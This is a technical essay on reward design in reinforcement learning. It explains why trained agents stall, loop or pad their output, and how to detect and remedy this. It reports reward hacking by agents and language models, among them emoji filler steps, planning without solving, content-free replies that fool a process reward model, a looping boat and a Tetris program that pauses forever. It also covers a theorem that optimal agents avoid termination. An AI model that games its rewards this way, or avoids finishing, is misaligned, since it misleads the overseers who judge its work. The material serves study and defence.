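Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded runs, without letting it experiment. The algorithms are deliberately pessimistic and give low values to actions that might lead to situations missing from the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this caution can matter more than the reward. They replaced the rewards in recordings of Hopper with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. The trained agents often did better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and stayed upright for longer. Some also did better than agents trained on the true reward.

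Recordings that end in a fall are short, so an agent that avoids leaving the recorded data favours behaviour that lasts a long time, whatever the reward. When Li and colleagues trained agents on wrong rewards, they removed the final steps into a fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. Otherwise, standard code would have given a fall a value of zero, which is the best value available when all the rewards are negative.

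They also prove that a pessimistic algorithm learns a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward in a given set, under some technical conditions and three main assumptions. The recordings must cover everything an optimal policy would do, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The recordings must also have a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward is also nearly optimal for the true one.

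The last assumption is hard to meet, and the results were weaker where it failed. In HalfCheetah, every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length does not indicate its quality. Agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than the recorded policies. They also tended to do worse than agents with the true reward when the recordings came from many different policies, because there were then many ways to survive, not all of them good.

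Caution doesn't always favour delay. Li and colleagues also trained agents on recordings of 15 robot-arm tasks, in which successful runs ended with a signal that the goal state lasts forever and failed runs stopped after 500 steps. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the failed runs had much higher totals because they were longer, and a compliance reward would favour them in the same way. But the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally succeeded at least as often as agents that copied the recordings. The recordings didn't show what followed a failed run, whereas the signal specified what followed a successful one. Without that signal, the same caution would probably have discouraged the agents from finishing.

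### A theorem about most rewards

The agents described so far avoided ending the episode because of a particular reward or set of recordings. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for most reward functions, optimal policies avoid a terminal state if it leaves fewer options open than the alternatives.

Suppose the corridor has two places where the agent can stay forever, and the absorbing state beyond the door is a third. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step can be assigned to these places in six different orders. In two of them, the absorbing state has the highest reward, so the agent should go through the door. In the other four, it should stay in the corridor. If the corridor had 99 places to stay, the absorbing state would be best in only 1% of the possible orders.

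In the theorem, "most" is based on taking any reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each outcome. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a perfectly optimal policy, and an agent that maximises its average reward per step over unlimited time. Under these assumptions, the reward functions that make it best to settle in one particular terminal state never outnumber those that make it best to settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score. A second result holds at any discount factor, but it requires one choice to offer a copy of everything the other offers.

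In the theorem, the terminal state gives its own reward at every step forever, whereas standard code sets this reward to zero. An agent that maximises average reward ignores any reward it receives only once. If the corridor gives any positive reward c per step and the terminal state gives none, the agent never leaves the corridor, however large R is. The threshold formula gives the same result when there is no discounting.

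Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random and that trained agents are rarely optimal. When the reward is known, calculating the agent's best policy is more informative than counting over all possible rewards. The theorem is more useful when a designer can't inspect the reward, for example because another network learned it. In that case, it is reasonable to expect the agent to avoid finishing.

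### Settings to check

Someone reviewing a codebase can find most of these problems by looking in a few places.

- The line that calculates the value target. It should set the future to zero for terminations only. In older code, a single "done" variable usually means that timeouts count as terminations.
- The observation used at a timeout. Many programs reset the environment automatically, so the next observation already belongs to a new episode. Dsouza quotes code from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, that retrieves the true last observation and adds γ times its estimated value to the final reward.
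- The signal for each ending. Success, destruction and leaving the permitted area may have different labels. Gymnasium gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. With that label, a robot that earns compliance rewards loses none of its estimated future by leaving the area.
- The clock. If the deadline is real, the agent's input should include the remaining time and the code should treat the deadline as a termination. If the limit only serves training, the agent shouldn't see it and the code should bootstrap.
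- Anything that changes the rewards before the agent learns from them, such as an offset, a subtracted average or a formula with a fixed sign. The threshold calculation needs the rewards after these changes.
- Settings that fix the length of episodes. In the simulated walking tasks, setting `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false lets an episode continue after a fall. In the imitation library, `allow_variable_horizon` switches off the check on episode length.
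- The last step of each run in an offline dataset. The reviewer should find out whether the data mark success as a lasting state, and whether anyone has removed the steps that led to failure.

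## Language models scored step by step

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is choosing the next token. The environment only adds that token to the text.

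One complete answer is an episode. It terminates when the model produces an end-of-answer marker, so the model can end the episode at any step, as the corridor agent can. If the model never produces the marker, a token limit cuts the answer off. Many training programs then count only the rewards earned up to that point, which treats the cutoff as a termination.

An agent that uses tools has longer episodes, because it may search a database, change a booking and ask the user a question before it finishes. *RODS* (2026) treats a user's whole task as one episode, even if the user gives several instructions along the way, and gives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Other programs also limit the number of turns, where a turn is one message or tool call by the agent.

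A single reward for the whole answer doesn't create the incentive to stall. A model that gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gains nothing by adding another paragraph. But such a reward can favour length if it counts things in the answer. Clay and colleagues rewarded a model for including a particular sentence anywhere in its text, and added a length penalty because rambling gives a model more chances to include it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write critiques, and report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that rewarding the share of a human reviewer's points that a critique covers tends to cause reward hacking. A model can raise that share just by making more points.

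### What a step score measures

A single reward at the end of a long answer gives a model little information about where the answer went wrong. Designers therefore use a process reward model, a second network that reads the question and the answer so far and scores the latest step, usually a paragraph or a passage between two tags. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores that measure whether the step is correct in itself from scores that estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from there.

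Neither measures rule-following. A support agent can calculate a refund correctly and still break a rule by paying it without checking the customer's identity. The mathematics experiments below therefore don't show how well models follow rules.

The same accounting applies to language models scored step by step. If each step earns a positive score and the program adds the scores up, the score acts as a bonus c per step, which ends when the model finishes its answer. Language-model training often uses no discounting, so the threshold (1 − γ)R is zero, and any step with a positive score raises the return, up to the token limit. Most programs also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original word choices. This slightly lowers the return from strange padding, but in the experiments it didn't always prevent it.

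### What happens when the scores are added up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points. One version of the reward also added a process reward model's score of at most 1 for each step.

The untrained model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores lowered it to 11.2%. The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got worse after that.

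The answers had become much longer. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote short steps such as "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then added steps containing a single word or an emoji. Those steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the answer's total return was 146.42. At those scores, 25 to 42 such steps add as much to the return as a correct answer.

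The way the researchers labelled their training data may help explain why useless steps earned any reward. They had another model continue each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing to a good solution is still labelled correct, because the earlier work is still there. Each step's score reflects the whole solution so far, so adding up the scores rewards the same progress again at every step.

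Gao and colleagues also tried two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment of the total for length, on artificial solutions with repeated or meaningless steps. With either remedy, a padded solution could still score higher than the correct one. The fixed penalty fails for the same reason as the per-step penalties discussed earlier. If a repeated step scores 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1, the step still adds 0.8 to the total.

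In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training on ordinary step scores, the reward and the length of the answers both rose quickly. A measure of repeated phrases neared its maximum while accuracy fell.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up step scores can also make a model avoid the task without padding its answer. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model that could give negative scores. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

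In this case, the model learned to plan without solving anything. The paper uses a nine-step answer from training, with three planning steps followed by six working steps, to show how this starts. Summation gave the first planning step a credit of 2.54 and every working step a negative credit, so the update made planning more likely and working less likely. Like the car that stays in the garage, the model avoided the only steps that could lose it points.

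### Crediting the lowest-scoring step

To fix this problem, Cheng and colleagues value an answer by its lowest-scoring step. Each step up to and including that one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get none. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.9, and adding ten more steps at 0.9 would raise it to 10.9. The minimum would stay at −0.5, because good steps can't offset a bad one.

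The change to the code is small. The program multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then adds up the results as usual. With the researchers' settings, almost all the weight in this example falls on the −0.5.

Training no longer collapsed at the start, and the model improved:

| Training | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, at step 80 | About 30% |
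| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest-step credit only | 49.3% |
| Lowest-step credit, plus checked answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

These figures don't show that step scores are better than checked answers. The five results the paper prints for lowest-step credit average 48.3%, not 49.3%, and 48.3% is also the average for checked answers. The higher figure in the last row comes mostly from one test of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. But these details are far too small to explain the difference between summing step scores and taking the minimum.

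Lowest-step credit removes the reward for extra steps and can instead favor answers with fewer steps, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. When no final answers were checked, the model began to exploit the scores at around training step 270. It wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the process reward model scored these replies highly because it could not detect that nothing would follow. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

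Checking the final answers didn't prevent every failure, though. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, it began to produce long, repetitive answers that ended with the right result, so the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates.

Scoring rule-keeping this way would have the same weakness as a single bonus for a clean run, because after one serious violation, a second that was no worse would not change the minimum.

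### Splitting steps and merging them

Unlike a delivery robot, whose time steps are fixed, a language model can decide how much to put into each step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model may put more or less into each step, depending on the scoring formula.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model that explains its judgment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One formula based 60% of the reward on the verdict and 40% on the share of steps that were correct. Qwen learned to split simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same correct result. The longer solution had separate steps for remarks such as "we need to understand the problem and the notation used".

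Rewards for the share of lawful steps encourage this padding, although the gain looks tiny. With one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. But the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), magnifies small differences. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Suppose all the answers in a group get the same verdict, and half have 19 steps while half have 39. The longer answers then get a credit of +1 and the shorter ones −1, however small the difference in reward. A designer who checks only whether the step bonus is small compared with the main reward can miss this effect.

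Another formula gave each correct step in a K-step solution 1/K points. A fully correct solution therefore earned 1 point however many steps it had, but the model still learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

The normalisation also helps explain this. The program compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in all the sampled solutions before adding up the results. Suppose a group contains two faultless solutions, one with a single step worth 1 and one with twenty steps worth 0.05 each. The average over the 21 steps is about 0.095, so the single step is 0.905 above it, while the twenty steps together are 0.905 below it. The process reward model still tried to judge the parts of a merged step separately, but it usually marked the first part correct, which kept the language model's credit positive.

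Cheng and colleagues also saw their model merge steps. They tried subtracting the average score per step from every step, which penalised solutions with more steps, and the model ended up writing one very long step.

A designer can penalise the number of steps directly, and both splitting and merging occurred under formulas without such a penalty. But the penalty depends on how the program counts steps. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) rewards correct answers that use fewer steps, and counts each paragraph as a step. According to the paper, penalising tokens instead can lead a model to stop reasoning. Counting paragraphs avoids that problem, but a model might then leave out the blank lines between them to lower its step count.

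Compliance rewards should be tied to units that the agent can't divide or combine at will. If a support agent gets a reward for each lawful message, it can get more reward by sending three short messages instead of one. A reward for each completed identity check is harder to multiply, at least if each customer counts only once.

### Paying for changes in the score

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2024. One of them, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 receives 0, and one that scores 0.6 receives -0.1. No step can receive a positive reward, so this is a penalty-only design.

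The other remedy, which they call Delta, pays for differences between neighbouring scores. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. The table compares Delta with the more obvious method of paying for the change since the previous step, assuming a score of 0.5 before the first step:

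| Step | Score | Delta | Change since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The intermediate scores cancel in Delta and in the last column, as in potential-based shaping. Delta's total is always the first step's score, and the last column's total is the final score minus the starting score. If the model repeats step 3 twice, the sum of the plain scores rises from 3.0 to 4.4, while the other two totals stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

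On the mathematics test, Delta raised accuracy from 11.2% with plain step scores to 30.7%. Clipping gave 30.3%, and clipping followed by Delta gave 31.4%. Training on correct answers alone had reached 30.6%, so the remedies recovered the accuracy lost with plain step scores but added little more. In a further test on six models with up to 7 billion parameters, combining clipping and Delta was better than training on correct answers alone on almost every measure.

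Delta doesn't completely remove the incentive to pad. It deducts a filler step's score from the reward for the step before it, but a standard learning algorithm credits a step only with rewards from that step onward. The algorithm therefore credits a filler step with its own score, and the last step with nothing from the process reward model. When the model could finish, adding a filler step still looks slightly better than finishing. Clipping the scores before applying delta removes this advantage, because a filler step can then earn no more than zero. That may be why the combination did best, although the differences are small.

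Later work moved closer to potential-based shaping. Zhang and colleagues' conditional reward modelling estimates the probability h that a step makes the solution go wrong, given that everything before it was right. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is never positive. If each of four steps has a 10% chance of going wrong, each has a reward of about −0.105, for a total of about −0.42. This total is the logarithm of 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, which is the probability that the whole solution is right.

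If the risk estimates are accurate, this reward gives a model no incentive to split or merge steps. A step with a 10% risk lowers the total reward by 0.105, and so do two half-steps that together carry the same risk. Filler steps add no reward, and each one lowers the total slightly if the process reward model assigns it any risk.

In the experiments, the new reward avoided the rise in repetition that ordinary step scores had caused. A model trained with the new reward and no checked answers solved 77.8% of the problems in one standard test, compared with 71.6% for ordinary step scores and 76.2% for training on checked answers. On a harder test from a 2024 competition, the figures were 43.3%, 10.0% and 30.0%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because that test has only 30 problems, and adding checked answers to the new reward lowered the result to 33.3%.

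Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the chance of success as the potential. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the original reward, but this means little here because that reward is zero without checked answers. The potential also isn't reset to zero at the end of the answer, so the whole return comes from the final potential. In effect, the model is rewarded according to the process reward model's estimate that its solution is right, with the reward spread across the steps. It can't increase this reward by writing more, but it can still gain by misleading the process reward model.

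A designer could use the same method for rules, with h as the probability that a step breaks one. The rewards would again be zero or negative, so the designer would have to watch for the problems of penalty-only designs, such as the agent giving up early.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists clipping and Delta alongside newer corrections, including a per-step length penalty derived from a trained estimate of the scorer's bias. Other researchers avoid step scores during training. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often help choose among finished answers but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues averaged 41.1% on three tests using only the final verdict, compared with 38% using checked answers. Their best method averaged 44.0% and used step judgments only to decide which steps should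 share credit for the verdict.

### Agents that use tools and talk to users

Agents that work over many turns could benefit from early feedback even more than a model solving a mathematics problem. *MUA-RL* (2025) lists rewards that earlier projects gave such agents for a valid output format, the right tool name, and the share of tool calls that run without an error. It drops all of these and gives 1 point if the agent completes the task while following the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and 0 otherwise, partly so that an agent can't collect rewards for correct syntax alone. Like the single bonus for a clean run, this makes following the rules a condition of the completion reward, so the agent earns nothing for extra turns.

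*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) keeps a bonus for tool use but limits what can earn it. The agent operates ordinary computer programs by clicking through the screen or calling a tool. A call earns the bonus only if it succeeds and changes something, and only the first time the agent makes that call with those inputs. The designers chose these conditions to stop the agent from collecting bonuses by repeating calls. The agent could still vary the inputs, much as the merchant could look for more trees to spare, so a limit on the total bonus would be safer.

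Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, compared two ways of combining rewards over a conversation. Their agents planned trips, guessed hidden stories and handled other tasks with a simulated user, for up to 16 turns and with no cost per turn. One version added up the rewards from all the turns, and the other gave less weight to later ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

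| Measure | Plain sum | Later rewards count less |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 0.508 | 0.565 |
| Turns up to the last reward | 6.18 | 6.65 |
| Score with extra weight on early rewards | 0.453 | 0.652 |

Using the plain sum of rewards didn't make the agents earn them later, contrary to what a simple stalling hypothesis would predict. The environments rewarded progress, so a turn that achieved nothing generally earned nothing. This is similar to rewarding changes in a score, and it removes most of the incentive to stall. The turn count also stops at the last reward, so it would miss any idle conversation afterwards. Discounting made the agents earn their rewards sooner, which fits *ProCredit*'s finding that discounting shortened runs.

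#### Rewards for asking questions

Asking a clarifying question is often right, and some operators require an agent to ask one before it acts. But rewarding each question also gives the agent a reason to keep asking. The size of each reward matters, as in *When and What to Ask* (2026), where the model gets a query with some information missing. A question about at least one of the missing items earns 0.8, and one that covers all of them earns 1. An irrelevant question earns −0.8, and answering too early earns −2. At the end, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and asking another question earns −2.

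Suppose a program added up these rewards over a conversation of flexible length. A model would earn 2 points for asking about everything at once and then answering correctly, but 3.4 for asking about three missing items one at a time. It would earn 2.8 for asking six relevant questions and never answering, even with the penalty at the end. This calculation shows what adding the rewards would encourage, but it isn't evidence that the trained models behaved this way.

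*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question according to how well it brings out the missing fact, and uses a separate bonus at the end to teach the model when to ask. The paper reports that the trained model didn't ask too much when given ordinary single questions. It also describes IGPO, a method for search agents that rewards each turn by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total increase in probability, so a search that reveals nothing new gets no reward.

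Penalizing questions can make conversations too short. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a user means, and each question reduces its reward. In one GRPO training run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or three. A model that had learned from examples asked the right number of questions in 66.7% of the episodes that needed three. After further training with ArCHer, another reinforcement learning method, it did so in only 34.2%. In most of its mistakes, it answered too early, usually by one question.

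A reward can also encourage fewer but better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to request missing details about programming tasks, with rewards for questions that were relevant and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, but it asked them all in one turn, so the study doesn't show what would happen in a longer conversation.

#### Rewards for following a policy

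There is little evidence on agents that earn a reward for every turn in which they follow the rules. In the closest experiments, by Li and Shi, agents earned credit for particular required acts, not for every turn without a violation.

Suppose a support agent earns a reward of 0.1 for each message that passes a policy check and 1 for resolving the ticket, with a limit of 16 turns and no discounting. It earns 1.4 by resolving the ticket on turn 4 and 2.6 by resolving it on turn 16. It could fill the extra turns with polite but unnecessary questions that pass the check.

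Researchers could easily overlook this, because they mostly judge such agents by whether they succeed in the end, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out. The agent in this example resolves the ticket and breaks no rule on either schedule, so its success and compliance rates would both be perfect.

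## Recognising stalling in a trained agent

A support agent that drags out a ticket and a robot that circles the block both look successful to a designer who checks only rewards and violations. Researchers have seen similar behaviour since the 1990s in agents that earned rewards for progress, ball contact, points or survival. Three of the best-known agents repeated a loop that earned rewards, and a fourth stopped a game from ending. None of them were rewarded for following rules, but the measurements that revealed this behaviour also work for agents that are.

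### Recorded cases

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal was far away, each lap took the bicycle 40 to 100 metres towards it and the same distance back, and only the movement towards the goal affected the reward. The total reward would have looked healthy even though the bicycle's path showed that it was circling.

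Klassen's slides include a small version with a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction and a penalty of 1 for every step. Stepping forward and back still earns 1 point overall. The penalty would have to be at least 1.5 to prevent this.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's loop in a 20 by 20 grid. The agent started in the corner opposite the goal and earned a bonus of 1 for each move right or down. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. They plotted the number of steps per episode, averaged over 50 training runs. An agent with the plain bonus got worse as training went on, because it learned to loop instead of heading for the goal. An agent that had failed to learn would more likely have stayed bad or improved slowly.

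Ng and colleagues give a second-hand account of a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. The robot earned a reward for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible. The match still ended on time, so the robot was delaying useful play rather than the end of the episode.

The scoring rules in Andre and Teller's *Evolving Team Darwin United* would have exposed the vibrating robot, though the paper doesn't mention it. Andre and Teller bred the players of a simulated team by evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. A kick improved a player's score only if the ball rolled out of kicking range, and all of a player's kicks together counted for at most a hundredth of a point, compared with a full point for a goal. Each team also had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds before it could play an opponent,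 so a team that only touched the ball would have failed before its first match.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score meant the agent had raced well. Watching the boat revealed the mistake, and counting finished races would have revealed it too.

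DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But by OpenAI's account, the score included little or no reward for finishing, so there was little or nothing for the targets to distort. A designer would have to add a reward for finishing before asking whether it was large enough.

Tom Murphy wrote the Tetris program in 2013 to play Nintendo games by search, without reinforcement learning. It recorded which numbers in the console's memory went up while a person played, then looked for button presses that made them go up again. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and, just before the stack reached the top, paused the game indefinitely. It never lost, so a count of its losses would have been zero despite the bad play.

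The boat kept earning points, while the paused Tetris program only avoided a loss, as did the merchant that circled near home under penalties. Removing a bonus stops a loop like the boat's, but it does not stop an agent from waiting to avoid a loss.

### Before training

The easiest check is to repeat the earlier comparison of alternatives using the real training code instead of a formula. The designer writes one simple policy that finishes promptly and within the rules, and others that wait, loop, finish late or leave by a bad exit, then runs them all. The results include the effect of every program that changes the rewards before they reach the agent, which a formula can miss.

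In Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid, with their γ of 0.99 and 1 point for reaching the goal, the direct route takes 38 moves and returns 32.4 points. Stepping right and left forever returns 50.3. An agent at the right-hand edge might do even better by pushing against the wall forever, which would return 100 if the program counts each push as a move to the right.

The hand-written policies should include some that the designer expects to do badly. Behboudian and colleagues point out that the flaw in dynamic potential-based advice, which Harutyunyan and colleagues invented, went unnoticed because the original experiments never tested for it. In the grid, those experiments used only advice that led towards the goal, so they couldn't show whether bad advice would mislead the agent.

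A designer can miss a loop, so the next step is to build a small model of the task and solve it exactly. A program works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state, given what the agent will do afterwards. Solving the model with several discount factors and time limits shows how close the design is to the threshold where stalling becomes optimal.

The corridor again makes a good example, with a completion reward of 100, a compliance reward of 0.5 per step and the door ten steps away. Suppose the agent has no clock and rewards stop at the time limit. It can leave when it first reaches the door or never leave:

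| γ | Leave at step 10 | Never leave, limit 50 | Never leave, limit 200 | Never leave, limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95.2 | 19.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| 0.999 | 104.0 | 24.4 | 90.7 | 316.2 |
| 1 | 105 | 25 | 100 | 500 |

With a limit of 200 steps, leaving is better at all three discount factors. At γ = 0.999, staying becomes better once the limit reaches 234 steps. An engineer who trained the agent on short episodes to save time, then raised the limit for the final run, could cause stalling without changing the reward. If the agent had a clock, it would wait until the last moment to leave in the two lower rows, whatever the limit.

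The training code should also be tested, because a mistake in how it handles terminations can change the result. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that imitate an expert or learn a reward. Two of the tasks have the same three states, and the agent can either move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or enter the third and end the episode. The agent gains 1 point per step in one task and loses 1 point per step in the other, so it should keep going in the first and end the episode in the second. An algorithm whose learned rewards always have the same sign will get one of the tasks wrong. The same research group later released seals, a suite that includes fixed-length versions of popular tasks, so the agent can't learn anything from when an episode ends.

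A designer can do the same with the corridor. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 1 point per step, so an agent trained with the real code should leave at 0.5 points per step and stay at 2. If it leaves in both cases or stays in both, something other than the written reward is probably affecting its choice.

### During training

Five measurements, plotted separately from the return, expose most stalling:

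- Episode length. Its meaning depends on the task, since short episodes are good when the agent has to reach a goal and long ones are good when it has to keep a pole balanced. Runs that time out need their own line on the plot.
- The share of episodes that end in a timeout.
- The completion rate, from a signal that is separate from the reward. CoastRunners' score couldn't provide one.
- Violations per completed task. Violations per step fall whenever the agent adds lawful steps, even if it drives no better.
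- The delay between the first chance to finish and the actual finish. An agent that loiters far from the door never gets a first chance, so its finishing time has to be compared with that of the hand-written prompt policy.

A language model agent can change its step count by splitting or merging steps, so plots of its behaviour should also show the number of tokens and turns.

Suppose the engineers test the delivery robot at three stages of training, with 100 runs at each stage and a limit of 20 minutes per run. The rewards and the five-minute prompt trip are the same as before, and the returns are undiscounted:

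| Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful seconds | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Average return | 562 | 952 | 1,174 |
| Unlawful seconds per run | 7.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Parcels delivered | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Average delay | 1.5 minutes | 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Unlawful seconds per delivery | 8.7 | 14.0 | 28.5 |

By the end, the robot delivers 20 parcels instead of 90 and drives unlawfully for more than three times as long per delivery. The first two rows still improve throughout, with the share of unlawful seconds falling by three quarters and the return doubling. Unlawful seconds per run are also lowest at the end, so an engineer who checked that measure without counting deliveries would be misled too.

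The average delay counts each timeout as 15 minutes, the difference between the limit and a prompt trip. If the engineers had averaged only the completed deliveries, they would have got 0, 5 and 10 minutes. That average becomes less representative as stalling gets worse, because it leaves out the runs in which the robot never delivered. In the late stage it would cover only 20 of the 100 runs.

The plots can still miss behaviour that doesn't affect finishing. Harutyunyan and colleagues also gave an agent a bonus for pushing a cart towards the side on which its pole was leaning. Long episodes are the aim of that task, so a loop does little harm. But a perfectly upright pole earns no bonus, so when the bonus is simply added to the reward, the agent does better by keeping the pole slightly off balance. Episode length wouldn't show this, but a few recordings of each stage would, and they take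 little effort to make. OpenAI similarly suggests that a very small amount of human feedback on the boat's runs might have stopped it from circling.

### After training

The simplest test of a finished agent is to change the time limit without any further training. Doubling it lengthens the episodes of an agent that waits for time to run out, while an agent that finishes promptly isn't affected. Halving the limit helps too, because it catches some agents that doubling misses. With an original limit of 200 steps, different agents in the corridor would behave as follows:

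| Agent | Limit 100 | Limit 200 | Limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes promptly | Finishes at 10 | Finishes at 10 | Finishes at 10 |
| Slow, needs 250 steps | Times out | Times out | Finishes at 250 |
| Never leaves | Times out | Times out | Times out |
| Waits, sees the steps remaining | Finishes at 100 | Finishes at 200 | Finishes at 400 |
| Waits, sees the steps elapsed | Times out | Finishes at 200 | Finishes at 200 |

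The last agent has learned to wait until step 200 before leaving, whatever the limit. Its episodes don't get longer when the limit is doubled, so an engineer who ran only that test would miss the stalling. With the shorter limit, the episode ends before step 200, so the agent's completion rate drops from 100% to zero even though the door is ten steps away.

The fourth row is an idealisation. A neural network that was never trained with 400 steps remaining on the clock may behave unpredictably when tested there. A shorter limit avoids this problem because the clock stays within the training range. If the results are unclear, the engineer can train a new agent with the longer limit and compare the two agents.

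An agent that times out at every time limit may be stalling or lost, so varying the limit doesn't identify the cause. Changing the reward does, but the agent must be retrained because rewards don't affect a policy after training ends.

The first change is to replace the compliance reward with a constant of the same size, given on every step whether or not the agent keeps the rule. In the corridor with 2 points per step and γ = 0.99, the new agent still never leaves, so the rule played no part in the stalling. The second change is to subtract the constant from the original compliance reward, which leaves only a penalty of 2 points for each unlawful step. If the agent now goes to the door, the designer has found the cause of the stalling and a possible remedy.

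The engineer can also remove the norm's trigger, for example by taking every pedestrian out of the delivery robot's town. A robot that was waiting for people to cross will drive on, even without retraining. If the robot earns points for every second without a violation, it still has the same reason to circle on empty streets. If it earned points for each stop at an occupied crossing, it can no longer earn them, and after retraining it should deliver the parcel. Without retraining, it may keep circling the old crossing out of habit for a while, so its behaviour is weaker evidence.

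### Lookalikes

An agent that doesn't finish may have a problem other than stalling, and the remedies for stalling could make that problem worse. The most useful check is to compare the agent's return with that of a hand-written policy that finishes promptly and lawfully, using the discount factor from training. In the delivery robot example, the late version earned 1,174 points without discounting, while a prompt trip earns 500. Lawful seconds contributed 1,134 of the late version's points and handovers only 40, so its advantage came from staying on the road. With a discount factor of 0.999, staying lawful until the limit still returns more than a prompt delivery, at 699 points compared with 407.

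If the prompt policy earns more than the agent, the agent hasn't learned what the reward favours. Some training code favours long episodes whatever the reward, so the engineer should rule that out first. The agent may also never have found the goal. Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents, for instance, stayed on safe squares although finishing would have earned them more. The engineer can check this quickly in a log of how often the agent reached the goal during training, even by accident, and can then start some episodes next to the goal. If the agent finishes from there and gradually learns to finish from further away, poor exploration was the cause, and a smaller compliance reward might only have deprived the agent of useful feedback.

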